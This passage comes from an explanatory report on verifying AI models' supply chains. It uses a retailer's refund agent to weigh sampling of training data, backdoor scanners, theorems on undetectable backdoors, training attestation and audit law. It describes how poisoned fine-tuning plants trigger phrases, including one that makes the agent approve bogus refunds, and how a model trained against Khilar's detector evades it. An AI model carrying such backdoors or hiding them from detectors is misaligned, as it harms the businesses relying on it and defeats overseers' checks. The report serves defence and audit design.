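The sample therefore has about a 22% chance of containing at least one poisoned document, which the reviewer must still recognise. The table gives the probabilities for larger samples and for a reviewer who recognises only half of the poisoned documents.

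| Documents read | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance of recognising at least one | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22% | 12% | 1,667 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 71% | 16,667 hours |
| 1,200,000 | 95% | 78% | 20,000 hours |

One person would need about a year to read 100,000 documents and about twelve years to read 1.2 million. Software can search all 100 million, but someone has to tell it what to look for. That is easy for long stretches of gibberish but hard for an ordinary-looking conversation with one odd phrase.

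A random sample is much more likely to include poisoned data when the fine-tuning set is small. If 50 of the specialist firm's 40,000 conversations are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 72% chance of including at least one. But the firm has not published the conversations, so the retailer can't sample them.

### Searching the finished weights for a backdoor

Without the data, an inspector has to look for traces of the backdoor in the model itself. Several research groups reported good results in 2026.

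Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor.

1. **Extract.** It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
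2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and picks out strings of text that keep coming up.
3. **Score the fragments.** It adds each one to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answer, and the model processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt.
4. **Test the best ten.** If any of them causes a large enough change in the model's behaviour, the scanner reports a backdoor.

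The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same arithmetic as for clean test prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes a search far easier than the earlier calculation of 10^20 possible phrases suggested, because that calculation assumed only the exact phrase would work. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers, and the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact ones.

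The retailer could run this scanner, since it has the weights. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Approving a refund falls between repeating one phrase and writing varied code, so it is hard to guess how well the scanner would work. The last step also used a different measure for each of the two behaviours, and bogus refunds might need a third.

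Triggers that are topics instead of fixed phrases may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This raises doubts about the scanner's first step, but it isn't a full test of the scanner because the outputs were short and all came from one setting.

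*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a different approach, which looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is almost useless on its own because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares the suspect model with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base and looks for tokens that stand out. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

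The table shows these results with those of *EntropyScan* (2026), a detector for models that read both images and text.

| Detector | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Two small language models, about 360 million weights each | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
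| *EntropyScan* | Vision-language models | About 97% of 96 | 0 of 96 |

Khilar's method partly suits the retailer's case because the base model is public, which makes the subtraction possible. But the tests used very small models, and Khilar showed how to defeat the method. When the attacker knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low, the method found none of the triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. This is a serious problem for any published detector, since attackers can read the paper. A developer could keep its detector secret, but then outsiders couldn't check how good it is.

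The high rates in the table also come from backdoors that researchers mostly planted themselves. TrojAI, a much longer effort run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, reached gloomier conclusions. It began in 2020 and ran competitions between detection teams. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), methods that only read the weights did best on small models and much worse on large ones. Searching for the trigger was probably the most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computation. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, and nobody in the programme could remove a backdoor and be certain that none of it remained.

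Reese and colleagues also found "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident when it learns a false shortcut from its data. An attacker can exploit these in the same way. A detector's alarm is therefore a good reason not to use a model, but it doesn't prove sabotage.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can, in some settings, hide a backdoor that no practical inspection of the finished model will find.

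Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and *h′* a backdoored one. An inspector runs a test *D* that outputs 1 if the model looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

| Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h′*) = 1] | is negligible

The test flags the backdoored model almost exactly as often as the one without a backdoor, so its result is almost no help in telling them apart. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

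The strongest version of the theorem holds even if the inspector has all the weights and all the training data. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model belongs to one of two simple families: classifiers built on "random Fourier features", or neural networks with a single hidden layer of random features.
- The trainer controls the random numbers used in training. It can otherwise follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data.
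- Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program. For the first family this is Continuous Learning With Errors, and for the second it is Sparse PCA.

A weaker version covers any classifier, but it assumes the inspector can only send inputs and look at the outputs. If digital signatures are secure, an inspector without the attacker's key can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

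The strong version does not cover the retailer's language model, and it does not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to a large class of deep networks, which are more complex. The backdoored and honest models in that paper are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would not help tell them apart.

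By contrast, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger from these examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn the trigger. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found that the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

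This result is reassuring about poisoned data, but it doesn't give the retailer a way to find fault (e), because the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples that contain the trigger and the retailer has none. The result would become useful after the first bogus refunds, when the retailer had some triggering messages to learn from. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

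Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it could have a backdoor. They suggest verifying the training itself. Their theorem shows that checking the data and the code is not enough if the trainer picked the random numbers. The verifier would have to supply those numbers, demand proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or get them from a group of servers, at least one of which is honest.

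### Records that a verifier can replay

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the training settings and the order of the data. The verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but it requires a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 saved copies would need about 14 terabytes.

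Jia and colleagues tested proof-of-learning on image classifiers with at most tens of millions of weights. In 2022 and 2023, other researchers produced false records that passed the check without honest training, partly by exploiting its tolerance for rounding. The method's original aim also differed from the retailer's. It was meant to show that someone had done the work of training a model, which is little evidence that the data was safe.

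*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes "proof-of-training-data", in which the trainer gives the verifier the full dataset, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A model briefly memorizes the examples it has just been trained on, so each saved copy should do unusually well on the data that came right before it. If it doesn't, the trainer may have lied about the data. In tests on language models with up to about a billion weights, the method caught the known attacks on proof-of-learning.

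The check is likely to be weakest against a small secret addition to the training data, because a few dozen extra examples barely change how well the model memorizes the rest. Both methods also require the trainer to show its data to the verifier, which many companies refuse to do.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that disclosure. It lets one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. The trainer would publish a cryptographic commitment to its data, which locks in the data without revealing it, and then prove that training on this data produced the model's weights. The verifier needs neither the data nor a powerful computer.

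Proving how a model was trained takes the trainer a lot of computing time. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a system that took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights, using 16 examples per step. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, one pass through 40,000 examples would need 2,500 steps and about 26 days of proving. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the same pass for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 50 years. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to be practical at that size.

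Even a faster proof would show only that the trainer used the data it committed to. Nobody else has seen that data, so the proof would still be valid if the data contained 50 poisoned conversations.

### Training on attested hardware

Protected hardware provides similar evidence with much less computation. The trainer runs the job in a trusted execution environment. If the attested code hashes the training data and the finished weights, the signed record links the code, data and weights. Anyone who relies on that record has to trust the chip maker and the code instead of a mathematical proof.

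*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) cites a system that fine-tuned language models such as Llama 2 in Intel's protected environments and ran less than 10% slower. But most large training runs use many GPUs, and the paper notes that GPU attestation is still difficult to integrate. An attestation from the main processor alone doesn't cover the GPUs, which do most of the computation. Someone with physical access may also be able to attack the hardware, a risk that the *Atlas* design doesn't address.

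### Atlas and the history of a derived model

Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues developed at Intel, applies this idea to a model's whole history. A small program runs alongside each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model.

1. It hashes everything that enters the stage, such as the dataset and the starting weights, and checks the hashes against the expected values.
2. It records the settings and operations while the job runs in a protected environment.
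3. It hashes the outputs and signs the whole record.
4. It includes the hashes of the earlier records in the new one, which links the stages into a chain.
5. It sends the record to a public log that people can add to but not rewrite.

Atlas is useful for derived models because a buyer could follow its chain of records from a fine-tuned model back to the base model and its data. An AI bill of materials may list the same base model and data, but the supplier enters them by hand, whereas in Atlas software records them as the work happens.

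In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and on search-ranking models built on two other models with about 2 billion weights each. They tested fine-tuning, not training a large model from scratch, and left training spread over many machines to future work.

Atlas would detect if someone altered the dataset between two stages, because the hash would change, but it would miss poisoned data that was there from the beginning. It also depends on everyone in the chain taking part. If the original developer never ran Atlas, the specialist firm's records could identify the base model but not show how it was trained.

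### What the consortia have committed to

None of the consortia appears to have promised to verify how any model was trained. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* describes the alliance's task as repairing and disclosing vulnerabilities. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes a broader scope that includes models, runtimes, identity, permissions, isolation and guardrails, but does not list training. The proposed SAFE exchange concerns what the Linux Foundation calls "learning from AI security incidents", and TRACE produces evidence about running systems.

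OpenSSF's plan to add training data sources to model signatures comes closest to a commitment. A supplier would then have to sign a specific claim about where its training data came from, though nobody would check it.

The Open Secure AI Alliance has members with the expertise to verify how a model was built. Researchers at two of them, Microsoft and Intel, built the backdoor scanner and Atlas, but neither tool was among the contributions that NVIDIA described in its July and August posts. The alliance could adopt the scanner fairly easily, since it needs only a model's files. Atlas would be harder to adopt because it needs the cooperation of companies that prefer to keep their training private.

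### What it would take to catch fault (e)

The main obstacle in the retailer's case is secrecy, not cost. If the specialist firm's 40,000 conversations average 500 tokens, they contain 20 million tokens. By the same rule as before, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on them takes about 8 × 10^17 calculations, or 35 minutes on one GPU. An independent examiner could repeat the run for a few dollars. The whole check would look like this:

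1. **Disclose.** The firm gives the examiner the conversations, the training code, the settings and the hash of the base model. A confidentiality agreement can protect the customers' data.
2. **Repeat.** The examiner runs the fine-tuning on the same kind of GPU, with the software set to do its sums in a fixed order, and compares the hash with that of the released model.
3. **Search.** The examiner looks through the conversations for anything that could have taught the model a backdoor.
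4. **Trace.** Somebody does the same for the base model.

In the second step, if a dishonest firm leaves out the poisoned conversations, the examiner's model won't match the released one. If it includes them, the examiner has a copy. A mismatch could also have an innocent cause, such as a different version of a software library, so the firm would need to have kept good records. The examiner could guard against tampered random numbers by supplying new ones, and the firm could then release the model trained with them instead.

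The third step is easier here than with 100 million web pages, because the examiner knows what the model is for. To teach a model to approve refunds against the company's policy, someone probably had to include conversations in which the agent approves them. A program can compare every refund in the data with the policy and list the exceptions. If several exceptions contain the same odd phrase, the examiner has found the trigger. An attacker might disguise the examples better, so an empty list would not prove that the data is clean.

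Nobody can currently do the fourth step for most models. The original developer's data may be secret and its training run too expensive to repeat, and even with full access a reviewer would face the odds in the table above. The retailer could avoid the specialist firm by fine-tuning the base model on its own conversations, which at this scale costs less than almost any of the checks. That would rule out a backdoor planted by the firm, but the retailer would still depend on whoever trained the base model.

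## From shared tools to an audit standard

Even if the retailer ran every check described so far and kept all the results, an insurer or a large customer would still have to take its word for them. The retailer might have scanned only its best-maintained server or discarded unfavorable reports. An audit gives outsiders a better reason to rely on the results because someone independent has compared them with a standard, which specifies in advance what the auditor will examine and what counts as a pass. Under a good standard, two competent auditors who examine the same server should reach much the same conclusion.

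### What a standard has to settle

The table lists seven matters that an audit standard must settle, with an invented answer to each for the retailer.

| Element | What the standard must say | An answer for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems and what period the audit covers | Every server that ran the refund agent from January to December |
| Criteria | What must be true, in terms that someone can test | "All model files are verified before loading" |
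| Evidence | What the auditor may rely on | Logs that the retailer's engineers can't edit, and tests that the auditor watches |
| Sampling | How many cases the auditor examines, and who picks them | 60 server starts, picked at random by the auditor |
| Auditor | What the auditor must know, and which ties to the company are forbidden | Experience with inference servers, and no shares in the retailer |
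| Opinion | What the auditor signs | A statement that the retailer met each criterion, with any exceptions |
| Failure | What happens if the retailer misses a criterion | 30 days to repair the fault, then a second test, then loss of the certificate |

The consortia's tools mostly supply evidence for audits. They can't determine what an audit covers, and that scope is probably the easiest part to abuse. A company can have only its best-run server audited and then advertise the certificate as if it covered the whole business.

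Accountants distinguish between "reasonable assurance", where the auditor has done enough work to conclude that the company met the criteria, and "limited assurance", where the auditor reports only that nothing suggested otherwise. The wording of the opinion matters because an auditor who did very little work could honestly say that nothing suggested a problem.

### One criterion, from tool to opinion

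An auditor couldn't apply the requirement "All model files are verified before loading" as written, because three of its terms are ambiguous. "Model files" might mean only the weights, or also the tokenizer and the configuration. "Verified" might mean that the retailer compared a hash with its own records, or that it checked the specialist firm's signature. "Before loading" might mean once, at download, which would miss fault (d), the swapped file.

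A testable version would be longer: "Each time an inference server starts, it checks every file in the model's directory against a list signed by an approved supplier, and refuses to load the model if any check fails." The auditor could then work like this:

1. **Find the servers.** The auditor compares the retailer's list of servers with the cloud provider's bills. If the retailer left a server off its list, none of the later steps would cover it.
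2. **Read the set-up.** The start-up script should run the verification command with the expected signer's name, and stop if the check fails.
3. **Try to get past it.** On a test machine with the same set-up, the auditor changes one weight and starts the server, which should refuse to load the model.
4. **Search the records.** A program goes through the year's logs and lists every start without a successful verification.
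5. **Sample what a program can't judge.** For some starts, the auditor confirms by hand that the key belonged to the specialist firm and that the right person had approved it.

Suppose the servers started 2,000 times in the year and the auditor examines 60 of those starts by hand. If all 60 are in order, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 5%, which still allows about 100 bad starts. If a server loaded a swapped file only once, the sample has a 3% chance of including that start. The fourth step should therefore cover every entry in the log.

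Suppose the search finds three starts without a verification, all on one night in March, when an engineer turned the check off to get refunds working again during an outage. Under a literal reading of the criterion, the retailer has failed, because the criterion applies to each start. A standard could allow documented emergencies, but the auditor would have to decide whether a two-line note from the engineer is enough documentation and find out whether anyone checked the files the next morning. The auditor would also have to decide how far to trust the logs. If that engineer could edit them, the absence of other gaps is much weaker evidence that the other starts were verified.

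The tool's output, "signature valid", is now evidence for an audit opinion, which might read, "The company met this criterion from January to December, except for three starts in March." The opinion is useful to an insurer, but it does not cover fault (e), the signed backdoor.

### What the consortia have promised

The Open Secure AI Alliance wants auditable systems and shared standards, but it has not promised an audit standard. NVIDIA says its NOOA framework makes an agent's behaviour easier to audit, and the Linux Foundation wants harnesses in general to do the same. These efforts would help auditors, but someone still has to write the audit criteria.

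The draft of SAFE, the alliance's proposed exchange for incident reports, comes closest to providing audit criteria. Virtualization & Cloud Review lists some recommendations the exchange might issue after an agent accidentally gets into a real system, such as blocking outgoing network connections by default and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. An auditor could test the rule about connections in an afternoon. But these are examples in a proposal, and no member has to follow them. Model Risk Bench offers common tests, but they would need pass marks to serve as audit criteria.

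A different Linux Foundation project comes closer to an audit standard. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn general standards into specific criteria that an assessor can apply to models, systems and applications. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Mastercard and Armilla AI, whose chief executive said that AI systems become more insurable when insurers can assess them against shared criteria.

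Appia's most practical idea is to pass evidence down the supply chain. If the specialist firm had shown that it met certain criteria, the retailer could reuse that evidence and examine only its own harness and servers. This would save a small company a lot of work, but it would also pass on any weakness in the original evidence. If the firm had shown only that it kept a description of its training data, the retailer would inherit that description without learning whether the data was clean.

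Appia has yet to write the specifications covered by the June announcement, so auditors cannot use them yet. In its FAQ, the foundation commits to producing "assessable criteria" but leaves open whether it will run a certification scheme. Someone else may therefore have to decide who can issue certificates and when to withdraw them.

### MOSAIC: coordinating what exists

Companies looking for AI security guidance will find too much of it. Ten respected bodies may give ten definitions of "AI risk", according to the announcement of MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), which GlobeNewswire (2026) published on 28 April. A week earlier, representatives of the main groups that write this guidance met in Washington and agreed to coordinate. The founders include NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, the Center for Internet Security and the training company SANS. MOSAIC counts eight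 founding initiatives, but the announcement names seven organisations because OWASP has two projects in the group.

MOSAIC does not write standards. Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange and led the meeting, said MOSAIC's job is "not to build another framework". Its first tasks include agreeing on definitions of safety, security and risk, and sharing plans so that two groups don't write the same document. The AI Exchange has contributed a taxonomy that links equivalent terms and controls in different standards.

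This work is dull, but it would help auditors. For example, one standard might require "model integrity verification" and another "artifact authentication". If a shared taxonomy shows that both mean checking a signature before loading, the retailer can collect the evidence once and use it for both audits. The mapping has to be careful, though, because requiring the check at every start is stricter than requiring it at download.

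Participants remain independent, so MOSAIC can't make any of them change a definition or drop a duplicate. The founders chose this arrangement to avoid adding another committee. It probably helped them reach agreement in one afternoon, but it will make a real conflict between two standards harder to settle.

### asago: from a policy clause to a control

Red Hat's asago (AI Safety And Governance Orchestration) is for a later step, when a company already has a policy and must show that its systems follow it. *Introducing asago open source AI safety and governance orchestration* describes how companies do this now. One team writes the policy, someone else reads it and picks out the risks, engineers build tests for them, and other people interpret the results and add safeguards. By the end, it can be hard to show an auditor which safeguard addresses which sentence of the policy.

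Red Hat wants to automate the chain in four stages. Take a clause in the retailer's policy that says "staff and software may read a customer's payment data only to serve that customer":

1. **Map the risk.** asago reads the policy and links the clause to an entry in a published catalogue of AI risks, in this case the exposure of personal data.
2. **Test.** It generates scenarios for this particular agent, such as a customer who asks for a refund and then mentions somebody else's order number.
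3. **Recommend a safeguard.** If the agent fails, asago suggests a fix, probably a guardrail at first, and the company tests the agent again.
4. **Deploy.** It turns the chosen safeguard into a configuration file for the company's servers.

At each stage, asago would record the link to the previous stage. An auditor could then trace the deployed guardrail back to the test that justified it and to the clause about payment data. In the retailer's case, the second-stage scenario could well have exposed fault (c), the agent that reads other customers' records.

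The audit trail would show the reason for each safeguard, but an auditor also needs to know that the safeguards cover every policy clause and that they work. If a program misreads a clause, its record will look orderly but document the wrong test. The company also writes its own policy, so it could have a complete audit trail for weak controls if that policy is weak. An outside standard would have to specify what the policy must contain.

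Red Hat's partners include IBM Research, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Alan Turing Institute. When Red Hat announced asago, the project was in its "formation phase". Developers could try the part that maps policies to risks and a separate tool for testing agents against prompt injection, but most of the chain was only planned.

### Standards that an assessor can already use

Other bodies have already published AI standards, so auditors don't have to wait for the consortia. These standards differ in what they cover and in who can issue a certificate.

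| Standard | What it covers | Who assesses | What it requires about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI work | Certification bodies | Documented procedures for choosing data and recording its origin |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | The certification bodies themselves | National accreditation bodies | Nothing directly |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix (2025) | 243 control objectives for AI services | The supplier itself or an outside assessor, through STAR for AI | Controls on training pipelines and data poisoning |
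| ETSI EN 304 223 (2026) | Basic security of AI models and systems, from design to retirement | The supplier or any assessor it hires; ETSI issues no certificates | A record of where the training data came from |
| NIST control overlays (in development since 2025) | Existing US government security controls, adapted to AI | Agencies' usual assessors; NIST issues no certificates | Controls for organisations that develop models |

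ISO/IEC 42001 has the most established route to a certificate. The auditor examines the organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. The certificate is not a verdict on any model, though people can easily read it as one. The retailer could earn one with all five faults on its server, provided it had sensible procedures for finding and fixing faults and could show that it followed them.

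ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to show that their staff know enough about AI to judge what they audit. A national accreditation body can check this and withdraw its approval, while few other schemes in this field have anyone overseeing the auditors.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is more technical and closer to the criterion about model files. The strength of the evidence depends on the level a supplier chooses in STAR for AI, the alliance's public register. At Level 1, the supplier fills in a questionnaire about itself. When the programme started in 2025, Level 2 also required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside body. A buyer who sees only "listed in STAR" should ask which level the supplier chose.

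For training, all of these standards mainly require documents and procedures. The specialist firm could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with a written procedure for choosing conversations, a record of where they came from, and evidence that staff followed the procedure. A diligent auditor might read some of the conversations. The matrix goes further because its control against data poisoning gives the auditor a reason to ask how the firm looked for poisoned examples. But none of the standards requires anyone to repeat a training run or check a technical proof that particular data produced the released weights, so the firm could pass every one of them honestly and still sell the model with the backdoor in it.

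### A self-assessment for comparison

RAID-AI, a free framework released in autumn 2026, helps companies find weaknesses that would expose their AI systems to ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, who lead OWASP's work on AI bills of materials, developed it over two years. A security team scores its own controls from zero to five on a website, which then produces charts and a PDF report. Some controls are general, such as recovery and staff training, and others are specific, such as protecting data and tools.

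The report resembles one an auditor might issue, and the framework links its controls to guidance published by NIST and CISA. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, RAID-AI doesn't connect to the company's systems or collect documents, so it can't verify any of the scores. Two companies with identical back-ups could give themselves a two and a four. Karimi recommends completing the assessment in a workshop with managers, engineers and AI security specialists, which should make the scores more accurate because someone there will know about past back-up failures.

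To turn RAID-AI into an audit, someone would have to define what evidence a score of four requires and have an outsider check that evidence. The list of controls would be a reasonable place to start.

### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

Legislators have begun to require audits before anyone has agreed on what the auditor should check. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as the only one that requires an independent audit of large developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that California's and New York's laws on advanced models don't require one.

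The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. This computation threshold is about 5,000 times the computation for the model with 13 billion weights in the earlier cost example. The retailer and the specialist firm are far too small for the rule to apply to them, but it might apply to the developer of the base model.

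From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Act fills in several rows of the table above in detail:

- **Independence.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- **Competence.** The auditor must have experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models.
- **Evidence.** The auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
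- **Opinion.** The report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, assess internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. The lead auditor signs it.
- **Publication.** Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

One rule on evidence could weaken the audit. To protect its secrets, a developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying or keeping them. Financial auditors keep their working papers so that someone can later check how they reached an opinion. An AI auditor who leaves with only limited notes would find it hard to show how they reached theirs.

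The criteria are a bigger problem. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which mostly requires the developer to write a framework, publish it and follow it. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it can pass by setting lenient ones and sticking to them. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. Those standards cover how an auditor plans the work and gathers evidence, but not how to decide whether a model is safe.

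The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights, but training data is not among them. An auditor could therefore complete an audit without asking what the developer trained its model on.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and it is negligible for the largest laboratories. They may worry more about a published report that lists "material deviations".

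### California: a register of auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Earlier versions of the bills give some idea of the design. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes minimum standards for any AI audit that state law requires and says a state agency would enroll auditors. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary of the bill as it stood in March 2026, also lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a system for reporting misconduct. If those provisions survived, a developer, and perhaps a member of the public, could complain about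 a careless auditor.

A register is only useful if companies have a reason to hire the people on it, and California's law on advanced models does not require them to. The register would matter more if a later law required audits or if buyers began asking for registered auditors in their contracts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) covers a June version of that bill, which concerned a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. A public commission of that kind could eventually write criteria that Illinois has left to developers.

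### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first three companies are not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. The one-page document sets out four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee that receives the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it creates no new legal requirements.

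The companies can interpret the word "evaluator" broadly. A firm that spends a week trying to get a model to misbehave is an evaluator. Its report can be valuable, but the firm need not assess the company against stated criteria or sign an opinion. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices themselves.

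Avani Desai, whose company sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the AI auditors, under a headline that calls the problem a "giant loophole". She would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work, but her question is a good one. ISO/IEC 42006 settles it for one kind of certificate, and California's register may settle it for others, but the accord leaves each company to choose for itself. The accounting firm EY has also begun advising company boards on the accord, in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

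According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the group's announcement on 4 October, the report is due in early February 2027.

### Who should write the criteria?

Some critics think companies write standards to keep legislators away. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said something similar when the alliance launched, and there is evidence for it. Techzine says the alliance aims to define safe AI use from within the industry. The alliance also lobbies against broad restrictions on advanced open models, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members*. Crowell & Moring contrast the accord, which the president called "self-policing", with his June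 order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine advanced models before release. On that reading, the companies' promises accompanied a lighter government approach.

The usual reply is that regulators need these standards. A legislature could hardly amend a statute for every new model file format. The Illinois Act requires each developer to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The EU's AI Act goes further and presumes that a company complies if it follows the relevant official European standards. Van der Veer, who helped start MOSAIC, co-edits the European standard on security. Without industry's help in writing such documents, the laws would be vaguer and auditors would have less to work with.

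American accounting suggests how both sides can be right. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that companies follow, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, recognises those rules and can overrule them. Auditors, however, largely supervised themselves until the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2002 Congress replaced private supervision of listed companies' auditors with inspection by a separate board, but it let the private body keep writing the accounting rules.

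By that comparison, who drafts an AI standard matters less than whether somebody outside the industry can reject it, inspect the auditors and penalise a company that fails. Under the accord, nobody outside the companies appears to have any of these powers. Illinois can impose penalties but leaves most of the criteria to the developers. California will at least have a say over who audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, quotes him as saying that California acted because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

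The accord has not displaced the state laws so far. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's rule, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A voluntary promise to hire an "auditor or evaluator" probably would not qualify. Congress could still override the states with a weaker law, and the companies could then point to the accord as proof that stronger rules were unnecessary.

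Industry-drafted standards are most likely to have a gap on training, because companies that keep their training data secret have an obvious reason not to write a criterion that would open it to an auditor. Illinois already gives auditors access to confidential material, while letting the developer require them to read it on site. The same arrangement would work for the specialist firm's 40,000 conversations. But an Illinois auditor can demand only what the audit reasonably requires, and none of the topics listed in the Act requires examining the training data.
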